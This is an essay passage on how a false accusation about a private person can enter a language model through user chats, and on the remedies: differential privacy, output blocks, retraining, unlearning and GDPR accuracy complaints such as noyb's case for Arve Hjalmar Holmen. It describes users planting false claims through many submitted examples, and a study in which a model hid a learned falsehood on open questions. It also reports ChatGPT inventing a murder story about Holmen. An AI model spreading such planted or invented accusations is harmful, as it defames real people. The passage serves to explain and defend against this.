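In differentially private training with ε at 0.1, adding one example can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. But if one user supplies 200 examples, the probability can rise by a factor of up to *e*²⁰, or about 485 million, which is no protection. To guard against a user who submits many false examples, the developer has to treat everything from one user as a single example. ICLE notes that differentially private training generally makes models less capable.

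### Removing a claim afterwards

If the model has already learned the accusation, Daniel can look for it by questioning the model himself, an option he lacks with a private note. He may still miss it, because models vary their answers at random. If it appears in 1% of answers and he asks 20 times, he has about an 18% chance of seeing it.

If Daniel finds the claim, he can ask OpenAI to block it from ChatGPT's output. Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to stop ChatGPT from giving inaccurate information about them. Daniel would have to prove his identity, link to chats that contain the claim and explain what is wrong with it. OpenAI says it considers the evidence he sends but "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". It also weighs his privacy against the public interest, and may refuse.

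A credit bureau has to delete an item it can't verify, but here Daniel has to supply the proof. Requiring proof is reasonable when a politician wants an old conviction to disappear, but it is a heavy burden for a tenant accused of a debt that never existed.

A block also has to recognise the claim in every form. When Alexander Hanff complained that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, OpenAI apparently stopped it from responding to prompts that mentioned him. He replied that this wasn't erasure and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* explains that name filters fall short because a chatbot accepts any text, and a small change in the question can produce quite a different answer. In a traditional database, an engineer can check which of all the possible queries return the item. A block on "Daniel Ortiz" would also stop the model from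 answering questions about every other Daniel Ortiz, yet miss a question about him as "the last tenant in Maya's flat".

Companies also train models to withhold personal data. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude not to repeat such data from its training material even when a user asks for it. This training covers more than a list of blocked names can, but both methods control what the model reveals rather than what it has learned.

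Retraining is the most thorough remedy. If the developer deletes every example of the claim and trains a new model from scratch, that model can't learn the claim from those examples. Doing this for one person would be extremely expensive, but developers regularly train new models, so a deletion can take effect in the next one. Anthropic, for example, leaves deleted conversations out of future training. In the meantime, the old model stays in use. The claim can also come back if the developer misses a copy or a user repeats it in a new chat.

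King and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further, making three companies delete both the personal data they had misused and the algorithms they had trained on it. As of 2025, none of its actions had been against a large developer of language models.

Unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining by adjusting the existing weights until the model no longer outputs the claim. ICLE calls these methods "technically immature", citing a 2024 paper by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues. The methods can make the model worse at other tasks or fail to remove information that is spread across many weights.

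It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. The model in *LLM Hypnosis* gave its usual answer to open questions about the invented creature, so a tester who asked only those would have concluded that it had learned nothing. When offered two options, the same kind of model picked the falsehood up to 65% of the time. To confirm that the claim about Daniel was gone, a developer would have to ask open questions, yes-or-no questions and questions that describe him without naming him, each many times.

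### Whether a model holds personal data

Which of these remedies the law requires depends partly on whether a model contains information about people or only produces it. Stout argues that a model's weights describe how likely words are to follow each other and, unlike a database, hold no entries that anyone could look up. On this view, privacy law should govern what the model outputs and how people use it. He reads existing American statutes this way. No provision of the FCRA, for instance, depends on what a model's weights contain.

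He worries that treating every false sentence about a person as a leaked record would push developers to suppress useful answers. But he accepts that an answer mixing real facts about someone with false ones can raise problems of accuracy or defamation. He also sets aside whether companies may train on personal data, and training is the stage where Maya's remark about Daniel enters.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their models don't store copies of training text. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority went further and argued that language models don't process personal data at all, partly because they break names into fragments such as "Mü" and "ller".

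Binns and Edwards reject the Hamburg authority's view. They point out that some OpenAI models treat "Müller" as a single unit, and that models distinguish one Müller from another by the surrounding words. They also argue that it doesn't matter that people can't read the weights, because people can't read an encrypted file either, and European law still counts that as personal data for a company with the key. Research they cite has traced particular facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, to specific parts of a model. They concede that the authority may be right about people with no presence online, because a model that says "Mia Müller has lied" may be combining a common first name and surname without referring to anyone.

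People who object to comparing a model to a database are right that nobody can open a model and delete a row, but the model may still contain information about Daniel. If training on Maya's chats made it more likely to say that Daniel Ortiz owes rent, the weights carry her accusation in every way that matters to him. The two sides disagree less about what happens when the model answers a question, which is where most of the harm to Daniel would occur.

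### The right to accuracy in Europe

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase what is wrong without delay. It also lets people request corrections. Under Anthropic's *Model training notice*, people who have never used Claude can report false statements about themselves in its answers. Where the GDPR applies, Anthropic replies within a month, or three if the request is complex. It promises a reasonable effort, but warns that a correction "may not always be possible" because the models are complex.

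A complaint from Norway concerns a false answer ChatGPT gave about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who is not a public figure. When he asked who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never been accused of a crime. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, so anyone who knew him would have recognised him.

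In March 2025 the privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. He had already written to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb argues that ChatGPT's answer broke the GDPR's accuracy rule, and that OpenAI in effect admits it can't comply when it warns users that answers may be wrong. It wants the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false answer, adjust the model, and restrict the use of Holmen's data during the investigation. noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT may be less likely to repeat the story now that it can search the web.

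The complaint has since moved to the Irish Data Protection Commission, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing. An earlier complaint over a wrong date of birth went to the same regulator and was also unresolved at the end of 2025. Both have taken far longer than the 30 days a credit bureau normally has to investigate a dispute.

The Commission may first have to decide whether the GDPR's accuracy rule covers an invented story. Jansen writes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears to be fiction or fact. The answer about Holmen gave ages, a date and a prison sentence, and nothing in it suggested fiction.

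Holmen's case differs from Daniel's in where the accusation came from. Nobody is known to have told ChatGPT that Holmen killed his children, and the model appears to have generated the story around a few true details. There may therefore be no user to hold responsible and no false sentence to remove from the training data before retraining. A new model could generate the same story or a different false one. The remaining options are to block the answer or adjust the model, which is why noyb asks for both a deletion and a change to the model.

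If a model repeated Maya's accusation because it had trained on her chats, the developer could find and delete her conversation before training the next model. If the model had invented the same debt, deleting her conversation wouldn't help Daniel. The developer should therefore search its training data for the accusation, including reworded versions, before choosing a remedy. Daniel can't do that search, and he couldn't tell which case was his from the model's answer, which would be the same in both.
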